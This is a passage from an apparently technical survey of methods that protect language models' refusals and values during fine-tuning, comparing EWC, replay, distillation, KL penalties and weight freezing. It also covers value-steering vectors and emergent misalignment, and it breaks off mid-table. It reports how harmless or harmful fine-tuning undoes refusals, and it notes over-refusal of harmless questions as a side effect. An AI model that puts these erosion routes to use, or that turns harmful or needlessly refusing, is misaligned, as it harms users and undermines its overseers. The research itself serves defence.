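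Li and colleagues could reproduce only part of SafeLayer. The method first looks for the layers where a model begins to process harmful and harmless requests differently, and this step gave consistent results on all ten data sets. It then narrows the range by strengthening or weakening candidate layers and counting how often the model wrongly refuses harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Li and colleagues did not have the original code for counting refusals, so they used GPT-4 as a judge, and its judgments closely matched a human rater's. Their counts did not match the published ones, and three sets of harmless questions gave different layers. For one Llama model, the candidates for the last safety layer were 16, 20, 24 and 29.

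They also built data sets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs, violence or cybercrime. The regions found by SNIP and Wanda tended to overlap more when the kinds of harm were closer in meaning (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). Each correlation rested on only ten pairs of data sets, and several were not statistically significant. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were 0.12 to 0.28. If "safety" is a family of behaviours with partly separate weights, such as refusing to help with drugs and refusing to help with hacking, then convergence is too strict a test. Someone trying to protect values would then have a reason to use examples of each behaviour.

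Li and colleagues tested moderate-sized models on mostly English data. They describe their results as a diagnosis of the methods' consistency, not proof that the methods fail at their original purposes.

### From refusal to wider values

Refusal may be unusually easy to locate. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's activations mediates it. Activations are the numbers a layer computes for a given input, and a direction is a particular pattern of change in them. Values such as fairness or caution about power show up in many more kinds of reply, so findings about refusal may not apply to them.

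Most work on wider values uses the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted human values into ten types, including benevolence, power, security and tradition, and grouped them into four broader dimensions. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, looked for neurons tied to each dimension. They had GPT-4o write 640 descriptions of people with a given value or its opposite, along with 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas. They gave a model a description and a question, told it to take on that person's outlook, and recorded which neurons were active. Each neuron's score was

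δ = (share of prompts that activated it under the value) − (share under the opposite value)

A neuron active for 60% of the prompts about people who value tradition and 55% of those about their opposites would score 5 percentage points. Su and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 3 points or below −3. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these made up fewer than 0.4% of the neurons, mostly in the middle layers. Strengthening 10 to 50 of them made the value more present in the model's answers, as rated by another language model. The effect grew with the number of neurons strengthened, while strengthening randomly chosen neurons made no substantial difference.

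The random control is good evidence that these neurons influence which values a model expresses. It doesn't show that they hold the model's own values, because the model was playing a part. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested whether this distinction matters. They collected 26,334 real questions from users and had models answer them in two ways, once with no special instructions and once with instructions to prioritise a given value. A language model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each of the ten values and each way of answering, Han and colleagues computed

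value vector = average activation when the answer expresses the value − average activation when it doesn't

This gave an "intrinsic" vector for values that training had instilled and a "prompted" vector for values requested in the instructions. Adding either vector to a model's activations pushed its answers toward that value. All the vectors came from English text, but they raised scores on a six-point questionnaire across five languages, by an average of 1.74 for the intrinsic vectors and 2.21 for the prompted ones. These gains somewhat overstate the effect, because Han and colleagues used the same questionnaire to choose where and how strongly to add the vectors. The vectors also worked on separate tests with dilemmas and real user questions.

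They then removed the shared part from each vector. The intrinsic remainder raised scores by only 0.47 and the prompted remainder by 1.62, so the power to steer trained-in values lay mostly in the shared part, while the prompted vectors had something extra. Much of this extra part was alike for all ten values. It seems to be a general tendency to follow instructions, because steering a model with it also made the model comply with more harmful requests. Someone who located values by asking a model to act them out could therefore end up protecting obedience to instructions along with the values, which would be bad for safety.

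The vectors appear to capture more than vocabulary. Chen and colleagues (2025) had extracted "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits, and the benevolence vectors were closer than the power vectors to the ones for altruism and forgiveness. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from text-based games, adding the power vector made models seek more power and commit more violations, and adding the benevolence vector had the opposite effect. When Han and colleagues plotted the common parts of the vectors, similar values clustered together, roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts.

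Of the three tests that Li and colleagues set, this work does well on reliability and has mixed results on locality. Han and colleagues chose a strength that lowered the model's MMLU score by fewer than 5 points, while Su and colleagues say that they did not evaluate factual accuracy or reasoning. Comparing intrinsic and prompted mechanisms is a form of the convergence test. The neurons pass it only in part, since some contribute to both mechanisms and others to only one.

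Another problem is that EWC protects weights, and a direction in activations doesn't identify the weights that produce it. Han and colleagues partly solved this by scoring each feed-forward neuron on how strongly its outgoing weights point along the value vectors. This finds the weights that write a value into the model's activations, but misses the earlier weights that detect when the value applies.

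### Whether location predicts where to intervene

Even an accurate map of where a model stores its values might not show where to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) examined this problem for facts. Other researchers had used causal tracing, which disrupts a model's input and then restores its internal signals one place at a time, to find the layers where a fact seems to come from. They had also developed ways to edit facts by changing the weights of a chosen layer. Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not show which layer was best to edit. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information in another, and they conclude that finding where a fact comes from and choosing where to edit it are different problems.

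A critic could reply that causal tracing had found the wrong place. This is hard to check because nobody knows where a trained model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one attribution method to grade another is circular, since their agreement doesn't show that either is correct. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by choosing where the information will be stored before the model is trained on it, so researchers have a known location to look for.

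*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a controlled test of that kind for unlearning, which means making a model lose specific knowledge. Researchers planted the target knowledge and located it accurately, but its location did not predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of weights varied with the unlearning objective and the type of data. The paper concludes that location is useful evidence but not enough by itself to decide which weights to change. Some of its comparisons combine results from different test sets, so the size of the differences is less certain than the general finding.

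Protecting a behaviour requires finding every place where a change could harm it, whereas editing or removing it requires finding a place where a change will have the intended effect. Sensitivity scores address the protection problem more directly than causal tracing does, so these results are not direct evidence against EWC. Overriding is the more serious concern. If training can override a fact by changing a layer that does not hold it, then it may also override a value without changing the weights that carry that value. Wei and colleagues raised the same possibility after a test in which they froze safety-critical weights.

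The important weights may also change over time. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines the pitfalls of locating components once and relying on the result while training continues. It finds that gradient-based scores predict later changes better than the other methods it compares, but identify only some of the components that matter afterwards. This favours the kind of score EWC uses, and is also a reason to recompute the scores from time to time, although new scores will protect the drifted values if drift has already occurred.

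### What the examples leave out

Every method here except choice by architecture starts from something a person selected, whether harmful requests, a questionnaire, a reward function or a list of values. That selection in effect defines the values, and it determines what the penalty protects.

Suppose a model's refusals depend on one weight, w₁, and its honesty on another, w₂. If a developer computes the scores from harmful requests alone, they might be 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. Later, the company trains the model as a sales assistant on conversations that reward exaggeration. The penalty holds w₁ in place but doesn't restrict w₂. The attack success rate doesn't change, so the method appears to have worked. A test that uses the same kind of example as the scoring can't detect damage to values that both leave out. Wei and colleagues took their scoring and test requests from the same benchmark.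 Su and colleagues wrote the data set they used to find value neurons and tested on part of it, though they added two outside tests.

The set difference can exclude weights that carry a value even when the examples demonstrate that value. Ordinary instructions mostly have truthful answers, so weights that support telling the truth are likely to score highly on the general-ability data. The set difference would then treat them as general-ability weights and leave them unprotected.

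A broader list of values helps, but any list has gaps. Schwartz's ten types have no separate entry for honesty or for accepting correction from people, which a developer of AI systems might most want to preserve. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) used a different starting point and derived five factors for language models: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Some of these match Schwartz's types fairly well, such as social responsibility, which had a correlation of 0.65 with benevolence. Rationality had no correlation above 0.47 with any of the ten, so examples built around Schwartz's types could easily miss it.

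The same difficulty affects measurement. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which covers 106 models and about 31.8 million queries, scores each model in each context on Schwartz's ten value types. To produce these scores, the researchers had to choose survey questions and decide which types each answer counted for or against. Protecting a model's values in this sense would mean preserving the balance among the ten scores, since a developer wouldn't want to maximize a model's attachment to power. Two researchers who classified the questions differently could disagree about whether that balance had changed.

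A value left out of the scoring may still get some protection. When Aljundi and colleagues split a task's facts in half, MAS scores from one half protected the other almost as well. Li and colleagues' results for single kinds of harm suggest that this protection weakens as the examples become less alike. A developer could measure it by computing scores from some values, such as refusals and fairness, and testing others, such as honesty and flattery. If the held-out values lasted no longer than in an unprotected model, the penalty would be protecting only the behaviours used for scoring.

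## Tests on the safety behaviour of language models

Companies such as OpenAI let customers train a copy of a finished model on their own data. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful, a case that researchers call benign fine-tuning. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting. In their set-up, safety training is the first task and training on the customer's data is the second, so they could apply EWC and competing methods as earlier researchers had applied them to digits.

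### EWC, distillation and replay

Alssum and colleagues started from Meta's LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with no safety training. They trained it on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then used low-rank adapters to fine-tune it on one of three tasks: school mathematics, labelling film reviews as positive or negative, or writing Python code. They sent the resulting model harmful requests from three collections, had another model judge the replies, and averaged the attack success rates (ASR) for the three collections.

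EWC used the penalty described earlier, with the safety-trained model as the anchor. The main alternatives were behaviour constraints and replay. Distillation, their version of learning without forgetting, is a behaviour constraint. It penalises change in the model's internal signals on the customer's own examples:

L = L_user + β · average over the customer's inputs x of ‖h(x) − h_safe(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the model's last hidden state, the set of numbers from which it computes its output, and h_safe(x) is the same thing in the safety-trained model. Dark experience replay (DER) keeps some of the safety examples together with the logits z that the safety-trained model gave for them:

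L = L_user + λ · average over the stored examples x of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) stands for the model's current logits. A-GEM also stores safety examples, but only to check each training step. If a step would raise the loss on the stored examples, A-GEM removes the part of the step responsible. With slopes of (3, −1) on the customer's task and (0, 1) on the safety examples, for instance, it would change the first to (3, 0).

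Alssum and colleagues tested two further methods. Refresh learning mixes stored examples into training and takes a small unlearning step before each learning step. MagMax merges models after training, keeping the change to each weight from whichever training stage changed it most. In the table, the task score is the percentage of test items the model got right.

| Method | Maths: ASR | Maths: score | Reviews: ASR | Reviews: score | Code: ASR | Code: score |
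|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Distillation | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

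EWC reduced the attack success rate on all three tasks, by about four fifths on code but only a third on mathematics. The model trained with EWC also solved far fewer coding problems, 14 of 164 compared with 34 for the unprotected model. The smaller differences in task score mean little. For example, the 2.8-point gap between DER and no protection on the 500-problem mathematics test is about what chance alone would produce.

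The penalty seems to have been too weak for mathematics and too strong for code. Alssum and colleagues do not report which λ they used, how they chose it, or whether the penalty applied to the adapters' parameters or to the full weights they alter. A badly chosen λ can remove most of EWC's benefit, as it did in Hsu and colleagues' long series. The comparison therefore shows that EWC did far worse than replay at one unreported setting. A search over λ might have found a better compromise on either task, though the penalty would have to be much weaker for the model to learn code normally.

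Alssum and colleagues cite synaptic intelligence but do not test it. The method would have suited their set-up, since a company that does its own safety training can keep the running sums the method needs.

Distillation used no harmful requests during fine-tuning, yet keeping the model's internal activations steady on mathematics problems was enough to keep it refusing requests about weapons or fraud. EWC also needs no safety examples once it has its importance scores, so the two methods worked under similar restrictions. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the attack success rate (ASR) with distillation was one sixteenth of the rate with EWC.

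### Freezing the weights behind refusals

Freezing some weights is equivalent to EWC with an infinite penalty on those weights and none on the others. Wei and colleagues scored the weights of Llama 2 chat models for their importance to refusals. In the 7-billion-parameter version, they then froze the highest-scoring weights and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers.

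After fine-tuning on 10 examples with no weights frozen, the attack success rate (ASR) was 53%. Freezing about 10% of the weights left it at 52%, freezing 48% lowered it to 34%, and freezing 67% lowered it to 23%. With 100 examples, ASR was 94% at every level of freezing up to 48%, and 89% with 67% frozen. ASR was measured on 100 requests, so the drop from 94% to 89% amounts to five replies and could be chance.

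The paper describes these percentages both as shares of frozen weights and as fractions of the safety-critical neurons, which could mean very different things. Each is 96.1% of a round figure (10, 20, 30, 50 or 70), and 96.1% of this model's weights lie outside its input and output word tables. The percentages are therefore almost certainly shares of the whole model, which means Wei and colleagues froze up to two thirds of it. Training the remaining third, about 2.2 billion weights, on 100 harmless examples was still enough to undo the refusals.

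This is strong evidence against protecting a model by freezing a chosen set of weights, at least in the one model tested. Wei and colleagues suspect that training builds new routes around the frozen weights. EWC restrains nearly every weight to some degree, which may explain both why it did better on code and why the model learned so little there.

### Weight constraints designed for refusals

AlignGuard-LoRA, from Das and colleagues, adapts the weight penalty to language models. It splits the change an adapter makes to the weights into two parts. The part along the directions with the highest Fisher values gets a penalty weighted by those values. The other part, which carries the new task, gets a milder penalty. Two further terms discourage the parts from overlapping, one by comparing them weight by weight and the other by measuring the angle between them.

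Das and colleagues built a test set, DriftCheck, of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. The safety-trained model refused 91.3% of the unsafe ones. After fine-tuning on a summarisation task, it refused 71.4% with an ordinary adapter and 92.3% with AlignGuard-LoRA. Accuracy on a standard set of language tasks fell by less than 0.4 points on average.

There are several reasons to doubt these results. The paper's main claim is that the method cuts the loss of refusals by up to 50%, but the figures above would mean that it prevented the loss completely. The Fisher values come from the new task's loss, so they don't pick out what refusals depend on. If the method halves the loss of refusals, removing all its protection should double that loss, but removing the Fisher penalty made it only about 17% worse. The term for the angle between the two parts is always zero, because the method defines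 them as projections at right angles to each other. The term therefore can't affect training, yet the paper reports that dropping it raised the loss of refusals by 11.4%. The paper also lists its model as "Llama 3 (7B)", a size that Meta did not release. AlignGuard-LoRA is therefore weak evidence that a Fisher penalty on adapters works, though these problems don't prove that it fails.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints*, replaced the penalty with a hard restriction on weight updates. They ran harmful prompts through the safety-trained model, recorded the inputs to one weight matrix in each layer, and found the directions in which these inputs were close to zero. During fine-tuning, they kept only the part of each weight update that acts on those directions, so each layer's response to the recorded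 inputs should stay almost the same.

In the earlier two-weight network whose only input was (1, 1), this restriction would block an update that raised both weights by the same amount, but fully allow one that raised the first and lowered the second by that amount. EWC, with its diagonal scores, penalizes both updates equally.

Peng and colleagues combined this with a constraint on activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refused. At each fine-tuning step, they ran some harmful prompts through the model and penalised any change in the features linked to refusal.

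The measure of harm was the share of replies to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. After fine-tuning on film reviews, news articles and mathematics, that share averaged 52.5% for an unprotected Llama 2 model and 10.8% for a protected one. Protection lowered it from 66.0% to 9.8% for Llama 3, from 42.2% to 10.1% for Gemma 2, and from 64.5% to 24.2% for Mistral. Average accuracy on the new tasks stayed within a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in all four models. The weight restriction and the activation constraint each beat most of the other defences tested when used alone, and the two together did best.

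The protection weakened as Peng and colleagues increased the size of the training steps. Unsafe replies rose from 35% to 68% with protection and from 53% to 80% without it. They tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on openly harmful requests, and say that subtler violations need further work. Neither they nor Das and colleagues compared their methods with EWC, so neither study shows how much the added components improve on EWC's plain penalty.

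### When the customer's data are harmful

If some of the customer's examples pair harmful requests with helpful answers, the training loss rewards compliance. Alssum and colleagues tested this by replacing part of the mathematics data with such examples. The table shows ASR in per cent.

| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
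| Distillation | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

Lisa, an earlier defence, uses safety data during fine-tuning and penalises movement of the weights, so it resembles replay combined with a uniform weight penalty. Alssum and colleagues went on to test harmful examples only with the methods that had done well on harmless data. This excluded EWC, so their study does not show how EWC performs when the training data include harmful examples.

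A-GEM was nearly perfect on harmless data, but when 10% of the data were harmful, its attack success rate (ASR) rose to 16.6% on mathematics and 15.0% on film reviews. Alssum and colleagues point to earlier findings that methods of this kind struggle when the tasks conflict. A-GEM only requires that a step not raise the loss on the stored examples, whereas DER trains the model to reproduce its old answers.

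Distillation's collapse is harder to interpret. Alssum and colleagues suggest that harmful examples differ so much from the safety-trained model's training data that matching that model becomes a difficult optimisation problem. They cite earlier work on distillation for this explanation but did not test it. Another factor may be that distillation uses only the customer's examples. When one of these teaches compliance with a harmful request, the training loss pushes the model towards the harmful answer while the distillation penalty pushes it back on the same input, and there are no separate safety examples to reinforce the penalty.

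The jump in distillation's ASR between 10% and 20% harmful data may be less sudden than it looks. In the main results, its ASR with 10% harmful data was the same as with harmless data on all three tasks, at 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%. Separate training runs would rarely agree that closely, so one set of figures may be a copying error. If so, distillation could have started to fail at 10% or below.

Models trained with DER sometimes refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, a drawback that ASR does not measure. With 10% harmful data, Alssum and colleagues found that these models refused 14.4% of such questions after fine-tuning on mathematics, 8.9% after film reviews and 16.1% after code. Models trained with distillation refused 3% or less, and unprotected models, which complied with almost everything, refused about 1%. Replaying refusals probably made the DER models more cautious in general.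 But the study does not give the refusal rate of the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, so DER may have preserved existing caution or added to it.

DER needed few examples. With 250 stored examples and 10% harmful data, ASR after mathematics was 2.3%, and with 50 it was 3.5%.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday query. Checking for this effect, called emergent misalignment, is a better test of protected values than checking for refusals, because the questions are ordinary and the failures are varied.

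Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways for a company to prevent it while a customer's fine-tuning is under way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on four data sets of subtly bad answers: insecure code, and poor legal, medical and security advice. They did not include EWC or any other weight penalty, but they tested two behaviour constraints. The first penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model:

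L = L_user + λ · KL(current model, original model)

The second method, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer. Like distillation, both methods compare the models on the customer's training examples.

Two other defences push the model towards bad behaviour on purpose during training. Preventive steering adds a direction that represents an "evil" character to the activations, so that training has less need to move the weights that way, and inoculation prompting does something similar by telling the model in its instructions to be evil. The last group is close to replay. Interleaving mixes in ordinary, well-behaved instruction data equal to 5% of the customer's data. In its most refined form, Kaczér and colleagues chose these examples by comparing the aligned model with models they had deliberately misaligned:

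score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε)

ε is a small constant that keeps the score from exploding when the aligned model's loss is close to zero. A high score marks an example that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one finds surprising. They removed refusals from the selection, because including them had made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

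The table averages the results over the four data sets. In each case, a language model judged the answers to 24 open-ended questions. The "trained field" is the subject of the bad data, such as medicine.

| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained field |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
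| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |

Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the last column as a success, because it means the customer's training still took effect. Someone protecting a model's values would see it differently, since selected interleaving stopped the bad behaviour from spreading but left the model as willing as before to give dangerous medical advice. The KL penalty also roughly halved that willingness. Neither the customer's interest nor safety is enough to decide which method is better, because a model that resists learning bad medicine may also resist learning something new and harmless.

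Kaczér and colleagues measured how much the KL penalty blocks new learning with an artificial algebra task in which symbols change their meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 30% to 38% of the altered problems right. With the KL penalty, it got 0% or 1%. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the model scored slightly higher with the penalty than without it (44.6% against 41.6%). The penalty blocks new learning more when it contradicts what the model has already learned than when it adds to it. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to mathematics problems, preventive steering at the strength used in the other tests cut accuracy from 91% to 38%. Interleaving did not reduce accuracy.

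LDIFS had almost no effect, even on learning in the trained field. Its penalty was probably too weak, although Kaczér and colleagues did search for a good strength. Alssum and colleagues tested distillation with a similar squared distance, on the last layer only. It worked very well on harmless data but failed when a fifth or more of the data were harmful. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, all of the data taught bad answers. Both results fit the idea that holding activations steady on the customer's examples protects a model only if those examples are mostly harmless.

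The KL penalty compares the models on the same bad examples and still worked, so the choice of examples for the comparison can't be the whole explanation. The penalty's effect may also be temporary, since Kaczér and colleagues report a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that misalignment returns after a little more training without it. Most of the figures in the table come from single training runs, and the models had 7 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter version gave similar results, except that inoculation prompting worked better.

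### Adjusting the penalty to the data

A fixed KL penalty restrains the model equally on every example, harmless or not. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, made the penalty depend on how dangerous each batch of training data looks:

L = (1 − β) · L_user + β · KL(current model, original model)

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

The safety signal s runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. If β_min were 0.1 and β_max 0.9, a batch of cooking questions would train with 90% weight on the customer's answers, and a batch of requests for weapons with 10%. Goel and colleagues obtained s in two ways. In the first, a simple classifier read the model's activations before the model started to answer. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the second, another language model, with 20 billion parameters, graded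 the replies.

Five small models were fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. Unprotected models ended with an attack success rate (ASR) of about 97%. With the adaptive penalty, the ASR was between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to where each model had started. Constrained fine-tuning, an earlier method, did nearly as well on most of the models, with an ASR of 4% to 14%. On five further sets of tests, the average harm score was 0.065 with the adaptive penalty, 0.089 with constrained fine-tuning and 0.629 without protection.

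In this experiment all the training data were harmful, so the best outcome was for the model to learn nothing from them. A penalty that cuts the weight of flagged batches comes close to deleting them, and a filter that deleted them might work equally well. The approach also depends on what the detector recognises. The emergent misalignment tests pair requests for working programs with subtly insecure code. A classifier that reads only the request would find nothing harmful, although a judge that reads the code might notice the flaws.

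Goel and colleagues also tested Lisa and found an ASR of 63% to 69%, whereas Alssum and colleagues found 1.8% after training on mathematics with 10% harmful data. The two studies differ in the share of harmful data, the number of passes, the models and the judges, and a defence's score is hard to interpret without these details. EWC's 44.8% and 8.7% come from a single set-up with harmless data, so they are a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

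### What each method needs

The methods differ in what a developer must keep or compute, and those needs may decide the choice as much as the scores.

| Method | Examples of the old behaviour | What it keeps for comparison | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Once, to compute the scores | Anchor and one score per weight | One scoring pass |
| Distillation, KL penalty, LDIFS | None | The original model | A second pass through the model for each batch |
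| DER | 50 to 500 in the tests | Stored examples and their logits | Training on the stored examples |
| Selected interleaving | A general instruction data set | Nothing during training | Several models score the data set once, then 5% more training |
| Coupled constraints | Harmful prompts throughout | Projection tables and old feature values | Training a sparse autoencoder |
| Adaptive penalty | Labelled requests, to train the classifier | The original model | A second pass, plus the classifier or judge |

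For a model with 7 billion weights, EWC's scores take 28 gigabytes if they cover every weight. Keeping the original model doesn't require a second copy of the weights if the developer trains an adapter, because the developer can run the same model with the adapter switched off. Kaczér and colleagues call the overhead of the KL penalty and LDIFS negligible.

Replay with DER can take a lot of storage. The text of 250 refusals takes up very little space, but DER stores a logit for every possible token at every position. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so 250 replies of 200 tokens each would need 1.6 billion logits, or 6.4 gigabytes. A developer could avoid storing the logits by recomputing them with the adapter switched off.

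The main argument for EWC over replay is that the old data may be unavailable. Distillation and the KL penalty don't need those data either, so EWC's remaining advantage over them is that it doesn't require running the original model alongside the new one.

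## Why protected weights do not guarantee protected values

Freezing two thirds of a model's weights, chosen for their importance to refusals, did not stop 100 harmless examples from undoing those refusals. EWC also performed much worse than replay. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how a behaviour can change while the weights most important to it barely move, and more than one may apply to the same model.

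### New routes around the old weights

A network's output combines many paths, and freezing the weights on one path does not prevent another from growing stronger. Wei and colleagues took this explanation from Lee and colleagues (2024), who suggested that fine-tuning may create alternative pathways. Wei and colleagues thought a new path could easily avoid the weights behind refusals because those weights are such a small share of the model. This was a hypothesis, and they did not trace such a path in their own models.

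The hypothesis fits what Lee and colleagues had seen in GPT2-medium, a small language model. According to *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), safety training shifted the model's activations away from the internal vectors that produced toxic text but left those vectors in place, and shifting the activations back restored the toxic output. If safety training usually works this way, later training only has to restore access to an ability the model still has.

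EWC should make new routes harder to build than freezing does, since it penalises movement in any weight with a score above zero. But the scores measure sensitivity at the anchor, and a path that is almost inactive there gets low ones. Suppose a model refuses a request when the margin

m = w·h − a·b·h

is above zero. Here h is 1 for a harmful request, w is a weight on the path to refusal, and a and b are two successive weights on a path to compliance. Safety training has left w = 1 and a = b = 0.1, so the margin is 0.99. The margin's slope is 1 for w and −0.1 for each of the other two. Fisher scores are proportional to the squares of these slopes, so the score of w is 100 times as high as that of a or b.

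If later training raises a and b to 1.1, the margin falls to −0.21 and the model complies, although w has not moved. Lowering w by 1.2 would change the margin by the same amount, but the EWC penalty would be 72 times as large, so EWC steers training toward the dormant path. A uniform penalty would have penalized the dormant path more than the change to w.

A penalty leaves low-scoring weights free to change, and some of them may already favour compliance over refusal. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest refusal scores, the model became slightly more resistant to two kinds of attack.

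In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) switched off the neurons that a language model relied on for refusing, then trained it on 1,000 pairs of good and bad replies and some ordinary instructions. The model learned to refuse using other neurons. The experiment restored refusal rather than teaching compliance, but it shows that a small amount of training can move a behaviour to different weights.

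### How curvature bends training toward sensitive directions

Harmless fine-tuning often damages a model's refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, began with a reason to expect otherwise. If refusals depend on only a few directions in a space of billions of parameters, training on an unrelated task should rarely move the parameters along them. On average, a random update puts a share d/n of its squared length into any d chosen directions out of n, which is a millionth for 1,000 sensitive directions and a billion parameters.

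Their explanation depends on three conditions, which together they call the alignment instability condition:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the Fisher matrix for a behaviour such as refusal has a few large eigenvalues, so moving the parameters damages the behaviour quickly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest.
- Initial orthogonality: when training on the new task begins, the slope of its loss has almost no component in those sensitive directions.
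- Curvature coupling: as the parameters move, the slope of the new task's loss turns toward the sensitive directions.

For very small steps, training for a time t moves the parameters by approximately

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg

where g is the slope of the new task's loss at the starting point and H is the Hessian of that loss. By the second condition, the first term has almost no sensitive component. By the third, the other term does, so the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows as t². Near the starting point, the damage to the old behaviour is ½(θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ − θ*), which grows with the square of that distance. The damage therefore grows as t⁴, and doubling t multiplies it by 16. If the new task pushes along the sensitive directions from the start, the distance grows as t and the damage as t², so doubling t only quadruples it.

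A two-parameter example shows the effect. Let the new task's loss be −x − xy, and let the damage to refusals be 50y², so that only y is sensitive. Both parameters start at zero, where the loss has a slope of −1 in x and 0 in y, so training at first moves only x. The slope in y is −x, so y starts to grow once x has grown. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 raises y from about 0.005 to 0.02 and the damage from about 0.00125 to 0.02, a factor of 16. The dormant path in the earlier example behaves similarly, because the slope for a is proportional to b and each weight makes the other easier to train.

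The loss of alignment that Springer and colleagues call structurally inevitable is inevitable only if their theorem's conditions hold. They found that a few directions did dominate the Fisher matrix, as the first condition requires. They did not measure curvature coupling, because computing it for a large model takes too much computation, so nobody yet knows how strong it is in practice. The theorem also describes only an early stage of training, before higher-order terms become important.

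The theorem's most important restriction for EWC is that it covers only training without a penalty. EWC adds a penalty that pulls the parameters toward the anchor more strongly as they move away. In the two-parameter example, the Fisher score of y is 100. Without the penalty, y reaches 0.54 at t = 1 and the damage is about 15. With EWC at λ = 1, y reaches only 0.01 and the damage is 0.005, while x still reaches about 1.0, compared with 1.18 without the penalty. The theorem therefore does not prove that EWC fails. In this example, EWC corrects the drift that the theorem describes, provided the score of y is accurate and stays accurate.

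The same reservation applies to methods that remove the sensitive component from every update. If the sensitive directions are correct and stay fixed, these methods prevent any movement along them, whatever the curvature of the loss. Springer and colleagues argue that the directions rotate during training, so a fixed projection goes out of date. But they also show that rotation adds only small corrections to their bounds in the early stage they analyse, so their theorem alone is weak evidence against such methods. A more direct reason for caution comes from *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which describes a method of this type and says that the safety loss may still drift because of its curvature and errors in the estimated directions.

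### A test of the geometric explanation

Springer and colleagues also tested whether movement in the sensitive directions predicts lost refusals. After fine-tuning a model, they computed an overlap score,

OS = Δᵀ F Δ

where Δ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher matrix from 100 safe replies, both compressed by random projection. Apart from the compression and a factor of λ/2, this is the penalty EWC would charge if it kept the interactions between weights within each module. The test therefore bears directly on EWC, since a penalty can protect refusals only if it is high when refusals are at risk.

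Two small models were trained on seven data sets, either by changing every weight or by using low-rank adapters. A language model then rated their replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Qwen3, all weights | Qwen3, adapter | Llama 3.2, all weights | Llama 3.2, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
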